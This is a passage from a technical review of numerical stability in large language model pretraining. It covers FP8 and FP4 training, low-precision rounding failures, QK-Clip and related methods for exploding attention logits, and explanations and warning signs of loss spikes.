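*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture instead, with a design called FOG. Most FP8 methods leave the attention computation in BF16, but FOG uses FP8 for every matrix multiplication inside the transformer blocks, with a single scale per tensor.

The starting point was the block that He and colleagues had designed to prevent outliers. It diverged early because the learned gains on its normalized queries and keys exploded. Holding the gains constant kept training stable until the learning rate began to fall, when it diverged again. Normalizing each block's output prevented this second divergence. In the same test, standard Llama 3, Llama 3 with Smooth-SwiGLU, and the OLMo 2 design all diverged before 20 billion tokens.

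At 8 billion parameters, FOG matched the loss of a BF16 Llama 3 model and trained 35–40% faster. Some of the speedup may come from the simpler architecture rather than from FP8. The 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 20 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Fishman's model had trained on when it failed, but a smaller FOG model remained stable for 420 billion tokens.

That longer run used an activation function whose output also grows with the square of its input, but the run's kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below Llama's, so quadratic growth alone can't fully explain the late failures in FP8.

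Kurtosis also gave an early warning of divergence. In one failing run, the kurtosis of queries, keys and values departed from its usual slow growth at about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm did not spike consistently until 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion.

Such a warning could have been useful in *Apertus* (2025), which switched the training of an open 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. The switch raised throughput by 26% and the loss by about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens the loss rose substantially, and *Apertus* rolled the run back and finished it without FP8. At the reported speed, those 300 billion tokens took about 9,500 GPU-hours.

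### Four-bit pretraining

NVIDIA's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers its own FP8 scale and adds an FP32 scale for the whole tensor. The competing MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, which can leave the top of FP4's small range unused.

Smaller blocks were not enough. Training diverged when every linear layer used FP4, and experiments traced this to the last few layers. For its main run, NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16 and added three techniques:

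- Stochastic rounding of gradients rounds 2.3 up to 3 with a probability of 30% and down to 2 otherwise, so the errors average out.
- Weights share scales in 16-by-16 blocks, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
- A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in each block by adding and subtracting them before rounding.

The transform turns a block with one 60 and fifteen zeros into sixteen numbers of magnitude 15. If the other fifteen numbers are around 1 instead, they become small differences between the sixteen results, which FP4 still rounds coarsely. The transform spreads the error instead of erasing the small numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains that transforming both inputs of the weight-gradient calculation leaves their product unchanged before rounding. NVIDIA found no measurable benefit from using the transform in the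 other matrix multiplications of a smaller model.

Removing any one of these measures from the 12-billion-parameter model worsened its loss. During the full run of 10 trillion tokens, the model's loss stayed within 1% of the loss in an FP8 run until the learning rate began to fall, and then the gap grew to slightly above 1.5%. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro was almost identical (62.58, against 62.62 for FP8), but its coding average was lower (56.7, against 59.5).

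This is limited evidence for ordinary transformers, since only 6 of the model's 62 blocks used attention, and those computed it at higher precision. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) reports that the gap between FP4 and BF16 grew with model size in Llama models, even with Smooth-SwiGLU and stochastic rounding. DeepSeek was more cautious with DeepSeek-V4, adding FP4 training for its expert weights only after pretraining. On current hardware, multiplying those weights by FP8 activations is no faster than using FP8 for both.

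### Rounding errors that always point the same way

Low precision can also make training fail through many tiny errors. For more than two years, users had reported that small GPT-2 models trained in BF16 with FlashAttention failed suddenly after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, replayed one such run with the same data in the same order, changing one part of the computation at a time.

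They traced the failure to the second layer, then to a few of its heads, and finally to one multiplication, in which attention weights multiply the values. Doing only that multiplication in FP32 prevented the failure. The chain of events has four steps:

1. Before normalizing, FlashAttention gives the token with the largest logit a weight of exactly 1. If several tokens tie, they all get a weight of 1.
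2. In the affected coordinates the values are mostly negative. Adding them with weights of exactly 1 tends to round the sum away from zero, so that −4.704, for example, becomes −4.719.
3. The backward pass uses this output. Because the gradient is usually negative in the same coordinates, the resulting error has a consistent sign.
4. The error changes the query weights in nearly the same direction for different tokens and steps, so it accumulates until the weights and then the loss explode.

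Attention sinks make the failure more likely, because tokens with very high logits are more likely to get weights of 1. The remedy, a dynamic maximum, shifts the logits whenever there is a tie so that every weight falls below 1, which doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. The remedy kept a small GPT-2 model stable for 600,000 steps with both AdamW and Muon. Qiu and Yao caution that they studied one specific failure and that their remedy may not help with others.

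### One trigger, several interventions

*One QK Channel, Many Sources* tests whether each such error needs its own repair. All six of its runs using a version of FlashAttention that keeps running sums in BF16 collapsed within 1,400 steps. Keeping the sums in FP32 prevented this, and one such run was still healthy after 103,400 steps. Standard FlashAttention already uses FP32 for these sums. Two runs with it stayed healthy, but they lasted only 4,900 steps, which is too short to show that it is safe, since Qiu and Yao's run failed after about 6,600.

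When the researchers instead rounded the gradients of feed-forward or value weights to 4 bits, the query weights still grew out of control, and normalizing queries and keys still prevented the collapse. When they removed the component of each update along the three strongest directions of the query and key weights, the largest singular value of the query weights stayed at 15 or less. When they removed equally large components in other directions, it reached between 237 and 491.

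The consistent sign of the error mattered more than its size. The original error caused a collapse in all five runs, but randomly flipping the signs of its entries, without changing their size, prevented collapse in all four runs tested.

In the most useful comparison for practice, training continued until a measure of the largest attention logits passed 30. The team then made one change and left the faulty arithmetic in place:

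| Change when the trigger fires | Runs rescued |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 |
| Normalize queries and keys | 4 of 4 |
| Scale down queries and keys that could produce logits above 30 | 4 of 4 |
| Soft-cap the logits at 30 | 4 of 4 |
| Soft-cap the logits at 30 without weakening their gradients | 0 of 4 |
| Dynamic maximum | 0 of 4 |

Soft-capping rescued training by weakening the gradients of large logits, an effect that is normally a disadvantage. Cutting the learning rate tenfold failed, as did rolling back, reshuffling the data and resetting the optimizer, though both restore points came after the trouble had begun. Every run that collapsed was using gradient clipping.

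It is less clear why the dynamic maximum failed when it had worked for Qiu and Yao. It may have been introduced too late, but switching the sums to FP32 partway through rescued training of a 350-million-parameter model. More likely, the dynamic maximum corrects only part of the error in this version of FlashAttention.

The evidence comes from models of up to 350 million parameters, with errors that the researchers introduced deliberately. The trigger also fired in a run without these errors, so it doesn't reliably identify low-precision faults. The final validation loss in that run was 3.37 with the intervention, compared with 3.60 without it.

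### Removing outliers or containing them

FOG, OrthoAdam and outlier-safe pre-training try to prevent outliers from forming, which requires some idea of what causes them. Finer scales, Hadamard transforms and a few high-precision layers only limit the damage, so a team using them needs to know that outliers exist and, at most, where they do harm. NVIDIA could find the sensitive layers by trial and error. Even Smooth-SwiGLU requires only knowing which tensor contains the outliers, not the theory of aligned weights.

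| Work | Largest test | Gap in quality | Speed-up | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishman and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, up to 2 trillion tokens | None clear on benchmarks | 34% over BF16 | Contains |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 230 billion parameters, about 1 trillion tokens | Loss within 0.25% of BF16 | Matrix multiplication up to twice as fast as BF16 | Contains |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Matches BF16 loss | 35–40% over BF16 | Removes |
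| NVIDIA | 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | Loss about 1.5% above FP8 | Matrix multiplication 2–3 times as fast as FP8 | Contains |

The longest and largest runs limited the effects of outliers rather than removing them, so research explaining outliers has contributed less to low-precision training than its volume might suggest. Limiting those effects may become harder as training gets longer. Chavan and colleagues found that outliers grew across three generations of vision models, each trained more extensively than the last. Removing outliers also allows simpler scales and FP8 attention, which are not yet routine when outliers remain.

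### How much compute this saves

*μnit Scaling* (2025), which uses fixed scales, reports that FP8 training is 25–33% faster than BF16 training for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Together with the other results, this suggests a typical speed-up of 25–40%, or 20–29% less training time. If DeepSeek-V3 would have needed 25–40% more than its 2.788 million GPU-hours in BF16, FP8 saved about 0.7 to 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $1.4 million to $2.2 million at the reported rental price. The overhead of DeepSeek's many scales could make the true saving smaller.

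NVIDIA found that an 8-billion-parameter model had a loss about 2.5% above BF16 when trained in MXFP4 and 1.5% above when trained in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing FP8's 0.25% gap with BF16 would take about 8% more tokens. Spending the time saved by FP8 on more training data would lower the loss by roughly 1%, so FP8 would still reach a clearly lower loss than BF16 in the same training time.

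The case for FP4 is weaker. Judged by loss alone, the 2025 method would have used more compute than it saved. The FP8 speed-ups are consistent with matrix multiplications taking about 55% of BF16 training time. If so, moving 84% of them to FP4 would make training only 11–18% faster than FP8, while closing a 1.5% gap in loss would take nearly 60% more tokens. However, NVIDIA could narrow the gap by switching to BF16 while the learning rate falls, and the gap barely affected most benchmark scores.

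## 2025–2026: controlling attention logits in very large runs

By 2025, QK normalization controlled attention logits in many models. The logits became a problem again when the Chinese company Moonshot AI combined the Muon optimizer with multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that cannot be used with QK normalization. Moonshot's engineers had been logging the largest attention logit as a warning sign. They then changed the optimizer to shrink a head's weights whenever that head's largest logit passed a threshold.

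### Why logits grew under Muon

Moonshot first used Muon on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model whose largest attention logit peaked at about 120 and then fell without intervention. In a later model with 53 billion parameters (9 billion active per token), the largest logit quickly passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2025) reports that logits this large usually lead to instability, including loss spikes and occasionally divergence. The paper does not describe this run as failing, so the large logits were enough reason for the team to act.

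The team's explanation starts from an upper limit on the size of a logit, leaving out the constant √d:

|qᵢ · kⱼ| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the inputs for the two tokens, and ‖W_Q‖ and ‖W_K‖ are the spectral norms of the query and key weights. Normalization keeps the inputs bounded, so logits can grow without limit only if the weights do. Adam's updates typically have a few large singular values, whereas Muon makes all of them about equal and so changes the weights in many more directions at once. The team suspects that this makes a Muon update more likely to push in a direction where the weights are already large, enlarging them further. This should still happen rarely, which would explain why only a few heads had exploding logits.

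The evidence for this hypothesis is incomplete. The team scales Muon's updates to match the typical root mean square of Adam's. Muon's updates have roughly equal singular values, so their spectral norm is close to the smallest possible for that root mean square. A single Adam step can therefore stretch one direction further than a single Muon step. For the hypothesis to hold, Muon's updates would have to line up with the large directions often enough to make up for this. The team found that Moonlight's singular values were more evenly spread after training with Muon than with Adam, but this does not show how often the directions line up.

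Su Jianlin, a member of the Kimi Team, reports in the kexue.fm blog post *QK-Clip* that DeepSeek-V3 also has exploding logits, although DeepSeek trained it with Adam rather than Muon.

### The search for a remedy

The team rejected soft-capping because queries and keys can keep growing behind the cap, as its own tests confirmed. QK normalization failed for a different reason. Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector c for each token, from which each head can compute its own key, cW_K. When generating text, the model skips that step by moving the key matrix to the query's side:

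q · k = (xW_Q)(cW_K)ᵀ = (xW_QW_Kᵀ)cᵀ

Normalizing a key means dividing it by its length, which differs for every token and head. Finding that length requires computing the key itself, which the model is designed to avoid.

Su reports that neither lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights nor increasing their weight decay worked. The most promising failed attempt normalized only the parts of the queries and keys that the model computes during generation. This kept the logits down, but the model performed very poorly on long texts. Su eventually realized that the largest logit could determine when to shrink the weights and by how much. The idea came partly from DeepSeek's method for balancing the load on experts, which also uses a hand-written rule to respond to a measurement.

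### QK-Clip step by step

At every training step, the method does the following:

1. During the forward pass, it records S, the largest attention logit of each head over the whole batch.
2. Muon updates all the weights as usual.
3. For each head, it computes γ = min(1, τ/S), where τ is the threshold. The Kimi Team used τ = 100.
4. It multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each.

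If a head's largest logit is 400, then γ = 0.25 and √γ = 0.5. Halving both the query and the key weights cuts the logit to a quarter, or about 100. A head whose largest logit is 80 has γ = 1, so its weights don't change. Clipping happens after the update, so it doesn't affect the current step's predictions or gradients. The finished model needs no extra operation.

QK-Clip needs an adjustment for multi-head latent attention, where each query and key has a content part and a position part, and all heads share the key's position part. Shrinking the shared part would affect every head, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the query's position part by the full γ. In the example, the content weights halve and the query's position weights fall to a quarter, so both parts of the logit fall to a quarter of their original size.

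The first version used one maximum per layer and shrank the logits of all the heads in that layer together. Logging each head separately led the team directly to a better method, because it showed that only a few heads per layer had growing logits. Clipping offset the growth in those heads, but it also kept shrinking the others' logits unnecessarily. If a layer needed γ = 0.99 at every step, a stable head's logits would be about 0.00004 times their original size after 1,000 steps, unless training restored them.

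### Clipping in the Kimi K2 run

Kimi K2 (unrelated to Mohamed bin Zayed University's K2 models) has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. According to Su, the first heads passed the clipping threshold of 100 around step 7,000 of about 220,000. For a long time afterward, Muon kept raising the logits while clipping lowered them. By step 70,000, the largest logit of every head had fallen below the threshold, and clipping never triggered again. It had triggered in only 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904. Su credits weight decay with the later decline and thinks clipping mainly helps early in training.

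To check whether clipping does harm, the Kimi Team trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one of them with a much stricter threshold of 30. Their losses were almost the same, with no statistically significant drop in benchmark scores, so clipping seems harmless, at least in small models. It is less clear whether Kimi K2 needed clipping, because there was no full-scale run without it. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded despite its exploding logits, and Su acknowledges that in lucky cases such an explosion only wastes a head.

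Other teams can now adopt the method more easily. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes hardware-accelerated support for it in NVIDIA's software.

### Shared keys in Motif 3

Motif Technologies used QK-Clip to train a model with 314 billion parameters on about 12.5 trillion tokens. In this model, five query heads share each key head. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that under the original QK-Clip rule, repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero.

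The company's explanation is that a shared key receives gradients from several query heads, and these partly cancel. If G heads share a key, the signal that restores it is weaker by a factor of about √G. Motif therefore made the keys bear less of the clipping:

r = 1 / (1 + √G)

The optimizer multiplies the key's content weights by γʳ and the query's by γ¹⁻ʳ. With G = 1, r is one half, which gives the original rule. With G = 5, r is about 0.31, so for a head with a largest logit of 400, the optimizer scales the key weights to 65% of their previous values and the query weights to 38%, and the product of the two factors is still a quarter.

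If several heads in a group exceed the threshold, the shared key shrinks by the amount needed for the head furthest above it. Sharing the key therefore brings back a milder form of the over-clipping that Moonshot had removed. In the example, the smaller key would still cut the content part of a head's logits by about 35%, even if that head was never above the threshold.

Motif also found a way to get the maximum logit from FlashAttention without recomputing the logits. FlashAttention processes the logits in blocks and keeps a running maximum for each row to prevent overflow in the softmax. Motif changed it to combine these row maxima into one number per head, which adds almost no computation. The optimizer checks these numbers every 10 steps, with a threshold of 100 for most of pretraining and 200 for the stage with texts of 256,000 tokens. As in Kimi K2, the largest logit triggers the correction,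 but Motif's work shows that the right correction depends on how the heads share weights.

### Limiting how fast logits change

QuacK, the method of Anson and Aitchison, limits how much each step can change the logits instead of correcting them afterward. It sets the learning rate of a head's query weights to

η_Q = c · η · ‖W_K at the start‖ / ‖W_K‖

where η is the base learning rate and c is a constant that has to be tuned. The rule for the key weights is the same with the roles reversed. No part of the method needs to know the largest logit. Anson and Aitchison derived the rule mathematically and logged the logits during training to check that it worked, so the statistic served only as a monitor.

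QuacK was compared with QK-Clip in 1-billion-parameter models trained with Muon. At a base learning rate of 0.0003, all the methods performed about equally well. At 0.003, QK-Clip did worse than QuacK, especially with multi-head latent attention, and at 0.03 it became unstable. QuacK remained stable at all three rates. With ordinary attention, QuacK was slightly worse than QK normalization but trained about 10% faster.

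Su also tried lower learning rates for queries and keys without success, but QuacK adjusts the rates as the weights grow. In Anson and Aitchison's tests, low fixed rates were stable but gave worse results. The comparison is weak evidence about long runs because it lasted only 5,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, and in Kimi K2 the first head did not pass the threshold until around step 7,000.

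### Finished models with logits in the thousands

A clipping threshold of 100 may suit a model that starts from random weights, but it can be far too low for fine-tuning. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) measured the largest logit of every head in the finished model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts. The highest was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. These heads direct attention to sinks, and their large logits come from learned constants that the model adds to queries and keys. Clipping at 100 would interfere with heads that are working normally, and the target for the largest logit would be about 1/48 of its measured value.

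The researchers also monitored the largest logit and found that this fine-tuning did not need clipping, since the logit stayed within 1% of its original value with AdamW, Muon and their own optimizer. To include QK-Clip in their comparisons anyway, they gave each head its own threshold, 10% above the largest logit that head produced in the first 10 steps.

Clipping raised accuracy on a tool-use test from 69.1% to 73.2% with plain Muon, but lowered it from 74.2% to 66.0% with Muon-RT, an optimizer developed by Das and colleagues. The gain with plain Muon can't have come from preventing an explosion, because there was none to prevent. Muon-RT estimates the direction of learning from the difference between the current weights and a running average of past weights. A clip suddenly changes that difference, which skews the estimate and makes the optimizer keep shrinking the same head. This can't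 fully explain the drop, however, because clipping the running average as well brought accuracy back up to only 67.3%.

### Instability beyond queries and keys

Su compares QK-Clip to an antibiotic, direct and effective if not elegant, and suggests clipping other weights wherever training is unstable. In *Musec*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) tested whether clipping only the query and key weights keeps training stable at high learning rates. They trained models with 491 million to 1.63 billion parameters at learning rates of up to 0.8. At the highest rates, Muon alone failed at every size, while Muon with QK-Clip failed at the two smaller sizes and reached a much worse loss at the largest.

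They then tracked the spectral norms of the weights in a 613-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.2. With plain Muon, the norms reached 300 to 400 throughout the network. QK-Clip partly limited the norms of the query and key weights, but those of the value, output and feed-forward weights stayed high, and the loss oscillated. A team that watched only attention logits would have missed most of this growth.

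Their alternative, Musec, changes the update instead of the weights. Instead of making all the singular values of the momentum equal, it reduces only those above a threshold D. The practical version replaces each singular value s with

D · s / √(s² + D²)

which leaves small values almost unchanged and never exceeds D. With Musec, the norms stayed below 10 in all parts of the network, and training remained stable at every learning rate tested.

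Smaller steps may explain part of this advantage. Liu and colleagues tuned D between 0.05 and 1, so by this formula no singular value of a Musec update can exceed one, and most are probably well below it. The same nominal learning rate would therefore move the weights less with Musec than with Muon. When they tuned the learning rate for each method, Muon performed as well as Musec. Their experiments are thus stronger evidence that QK-Clip leaves other weights unprotected than that a well-tuned large run needs Musec.

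### Large Muon runs without clipping

Both DeepSeek and Alibaba have trained large models with Muon and without QK-Clip. To keep attention logits from exploding, DeepSeek chose an attention design for DeepSeek-V4 that lets it normalize queries and keys directly, so the optimizer does not need to correct large logits.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also trained without loss spikes. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* credits the gated residual with making clipping unnecessary, but the team's stress tests did not track attention logits. The team used the largest activation to guide the design and did not report using the largest logit.

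Attention logits can grow even when activations in the residual stream are small, because the query and key weights can still grow. Other features of the model probably helped keep the logits small. Three of every four layers replace softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet, which summarizes earlier text in a fixed-size memory and scales queries and keys to length one. Only the remaining quarter could have had the problem Moonshot faced.

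The Qwen Team also applies Muon separately to each head's query, key and value weights, which improved the loss and benchmark scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same change for query and key weights and reports that it also worked better in GLM-5 and Kimi-K3. The reason DeepSeek gives is that heads differ too much to share one update rule, not that their logits grow. Separate updates are still consistent with Moonshot's finding that logits explode in only a few heads.

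Gating the attention output may not be enough to replace clipping. *Motif 3* reports using QK-Clip throughout pretraining, even though its model has the attention gate from Qwen3-Next, an earlier model from Alibaba.

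## 2022–2026: what precedes a sudden loss spike

Controlling attention logits does not prevent every loss spike. Chen and colleagues used QK normalization in all their runs and still got sudden spikes at high learning rates. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 65-billion-parameter model that needed 30 extra days of training because of loss spikes.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, each with its own warning sign:

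| Explanation | What should change before a spike | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too large for the curvature of the loss | Curvature passes a limit set by the learning rate | Lower learning rate |
| Outdated averages in Adam | Gradients outgrow Adam's average of their squares | Lower β₂ |
| Correlated updates in Adam | Many weights in a layer move by nearly the maximum amount at once | Lower learning rate or ε |
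| Embeddings too small | The gradient norm jumps | Larger embeddings, smaller initial weights |

### Steps too large for the curvature

Suppose the loss near a minimum is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. Each step of simple gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. x changes sign at every step whether ηλ is 1.9 or 2.1, but it shrinks by 10% per step at 1.9 and grows by 10% at 2.1, which makes the loss 6.7 times as large after ten steps. The loss therefore grows when λ exceeds 2/η.

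Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) studied the same limit for Adam in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the curvature that matters is the one after rescaling. Momentum raises the limit to

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η for the usual β₁ of 0.9. When they trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, the rescaled curvature rose to about this limit and then hovered there.

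Lowering the learning rate η helps because it raises the curvature limit, 2/η. But healthy training can stay at this limit for a long time, so reaching it is a poor warning sign. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer with simple gradient descent and found several directions whose curvature was 5–14% above the limit, while the curvature along the actual step equaled it. Farid concludes that exceeding the limit does not by itself signal divergence.

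Loss can spike without a rise in curvature. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* produces spikes in a linear model with constant curvature, where input coordinate i has a typical size of i^(−α). With α = 0.3, raising the learning rate made training diverge without any spikes. When α was 0.9, so that a few coordinates dominated, the loss spiked under both simple gradient descent and Adam at learning rates close to divergence.

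In this model, the spikes come from the random choice of training examples. For small batches of size B, simple gradient descent becomes unstable at the learning rate η that satisfies

(1/B) · Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2 − ηλᵢ) = 1

The limit on the learning rate thus depends on the curvature in all directions, not just the steepest one. With 10,000 directions of curvature 1 and a batch size of 8, the limit is about 0.0016, whereas the full-batch limit would be 2.

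### Outdated and correlated averages in Adam

Adam divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. With β₂ = 0.999, the average of squares covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, while the average gradient covers about ten. If gradients suddenly grow, the numerator reflects the increase long before the denominator does.

Suppose a weight's gradients have had a typical size of 1 and have averaged out to zero, and they then stay at 10. Adam's update, as a multiple of the learning rate, is:

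| Steps since the change | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 1.02 |

A perfectly steady gradient gives an update of 1, so the outdated average makes some steps more than four times too large. Lowering β₂ fixes this but makes the average noisier.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) supports this explanation. In its experiments, loss spikes occurred one to eight steps after the squared gradients outgrew Adam's running average of them. In *Simulating Training Spikes*, a normal run and a spiky one differed only in β₂. Varying β₂ on a schedule during training avoided the spikes and improved performance.

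Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) propose a different explanation in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*. Normally, a weight's gradients vary in sign from step to step and partly cancel. With β₁ = 0.9 and independent gradients, the typical update is about 0.23 times the learning rate. If successive gradients become correlated, the updates approach the full learning rate. Many weights can then move by that amount at once in a direction that no longer lowers the loss.

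"A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning" (2023) suggests that the instability can begin when a layer's gradients shrink to about the size of Adam's ε, so lowering ε might help. The pattern occurred in real training runs of language models with 7 to 546 billion parameters, but a few large runs cannot establish that it causes most spikes.

### Small embeddings and large gradients

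Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, look for the cause in the model's initial weights. A block computes x + F(norm(x)), and the normalization divides by the typical size σ of the coordinates of x. In the backward pass, a block can therefore multiply the gradient by up to about

1 + ‖F‖/σ

where ‖F‖ is the most that F can stretch a small change in its input. If ‖F‖ is 1, this factor is 51 for σ = 0.02 and only 2 for σ = 1. Their remedy is to scale up the embeddings and start the blocks with small weights, and models that met both conditions trained without spikes.

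This fits the GLM-130B team's observation that jumps in the gradient norm usually came from the embedding layer. But Kumar and colleagues point out that scaling the initial weights cannot adapt to later changes in training.

Their own method, ZClip, responds at every step. It tracks the recent mean μ and standard deviation s of the gradient norm. If the current norm is z standard deviations above the mean and z exceeds 2.5, ZClip shrinks the norm to

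μ + (2.5²/z) · s

When gradient norms have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, ZClip reduces a norm of 0.9 to about 0.22. The usual fixed threshold of 1.0 would leave that gradient unchanged. In a 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.003, training diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed threshold, but remained stable with ZClip. ZClip does not need to forecast spikes, because the gradient is available before the weights change.

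### Spike counts in open training runs

The K2 Team's spike detector, which *K2-V2* introduced, computes

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance from the running median, measured over the preceding 1% of the run. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The K2 Team counted spikes both on the path that led to each final model and on branches that it abandoned after going back to a checkpoint:

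| Model | Spikes on final path | Per 100,000 steps | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 11 | 2 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 225 | 20 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 403 | 37 | 106 | 43% |
| 32B | 100 | 9 | 5 | 52% |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 40 | 184 | 49% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 30 | 38 | 62% |

In the first phase of training the 375-billion-parameter flagship model, half of the loss spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but the median peak was about 17 times the usual fluctuation.

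Data alone cannot explain these spike counts, because the 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches in the same order. They also had the same width and learning rate, yet the smaller model spiked over seven times as often on its final path. The 36B model has more layers, uses mixture-of-experts layers and gates its attention output, and the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

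The learning rate probably affects when spikes happen. *K2-V2* lowered it gradually through most of pretraining, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40%. Among the later models, only the 0.9B one used a similar schedule, and its spikes also came mostly early. The others kept the learning rate at its peak, and their spikes were spread more evenly. This pattern fits the curvature explanation, but it could also arise because a lower learning rate makes Adam's faulty steps smaller.

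All six models used a β₂ of 0.95, so lowering β₂ to that value is not enough to eliminate spikes.

### The trigger and the underlying instability

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues separated the event that sets off a spike from the condition that makes the model vulnerable. In a 162-million-parameter model, a few tokens accounted for most of the increase in loss. In the most extreme case, the text ended with "Command" and the correct next token was "ery", for "Commandery". The model gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on that prediction was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats.

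Ignoring as few as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping the whole batch only delayed the next spike. With learned gains added to the RMSNorm layers, all five runs trained smoothly, while matching runs without gains all spiked. The tokens therefore triggered the spikes, but the instability was in the model. Many current models already have such gains, so their spikes may have a different cause.

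The same paper found an earlier warning of slow divergence in the rounding error of the output logits. The researchers measured this error by recomputing the BF16 logits in FP32 from the same inputs and comparing the two. In 28-million-parameter models, it grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged.

The growth starts with Adam. The gradients for the output logits sum to zero across the vocabulary, so simple gradient descent leaves the average output embedding unchanged. Adam rescales each entry separately, so its updates no longer sum to zero. For example, gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 sum to zero, but on its first step Adam turns them into one increase and two decreases of equal size.

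Z-loss, re-centering the output embeddings after each step, and training the output layer with SGD plus momentum all kept the rounding error small and prevented divergence in five out of five runs. This makes rounding error a promising statistic to monitor, but the evidence comes from small models at very high learning rates. The failure also builds up slowly, so the statistic has much more time to change than it would in a spike lasting four steps.

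### Outliers and routing in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek also found that going back to a checkpoint did not stop spikes from returning. In DeepSeek-V4, spikes consistently occurred with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make the outliers worse. The model's optimizer, Muon, keeps no average of squared gradients, so an outdated average could have affected only the parts still on AdamW, such as the embeddings and the output layer. Those parts used a β₂ of 0.95 and an ε of 10⁻²⁰, which makes the Adam-based explanations unlikely.

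DeepSeek's first remedy, anticipatory routing, uses slightly older parameters to choose the experts:

1. Some steps before step t, the system fetches the data for step t.
2. It runs the model forward with its parameters at that time and saves each token's choice of experts.
3. At step t, the current parameters do all the other computation, but tokens go to the experts chosen earlier.

Using older parameters to choose experts is meant to break a cycle in which routing and outliers make each other worse, because the latest update can't immediately change which experts a token reaches. The extra forward pass adds about 20% to training time while the method is active. To limit this overhead, DeepSeek turns the method on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later returns to normal training. If it were active for 5% of a run, it would add about 1% to the total time.

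The other remedy, SwiGLU clamping, limits outliers directly. In SwiGLU's product of SiLU(xA) and xB, DeepSeek limits xB to between −10 and 10 and caps xA at 10. xA needs no lower limit because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Each product is therefore within ±100 when it enters the block's final matrix. DeepSeek used clamping throughout the training of both V4 models and credits the idea to OpenAI.

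DeepSeek reports that both techniques stabilized training without making the model worse, but says it has no full theory of why they work. It does not report how many spikes occurred with and without each technique. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no spikes when trained without a SwiGLU limit, so large mixture-of-experts models do not always need one.

Independent evidence also links loss spikes to the experts. In *EnergyCal*, Fujitake (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with Muon. An expert that receives no tokens in a step can still change, because it keeps momentum from earlier steps. Shrinking the updates to experts whose update matrices had a small overall norm cut the total excess loss during spikes by about 96% on average across two settings.

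No run in the experiment shrank all expert updates equally, so the improvement may have come from smaller steps. Changing single updates did not prevent either of the two spikes that Fujitake examined closely, which suggests that the problem had started earlier.

### How much warning internal statistics give

The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm could warn of loss spikes in its flagship model. It estimated the chance that a spike would begin at each step, taking into account recent spikes and restarts. When the gradient norm over the preceding ten steps was one standard deviation above normal, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. The norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. *K2-Horizon* warns that even the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself.

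Because spikes are rare, doubling the odds is not enough for a useful alarm. The first phase had 267 spikes in more than 210,000 steps, so one began on at most 0.13% of steps. Even if the norm were three standard deviations above normal, the chance of a spike at the next step would be below 1%, so an engineer who stopped the run each time would nearly always do so unnecessarily.

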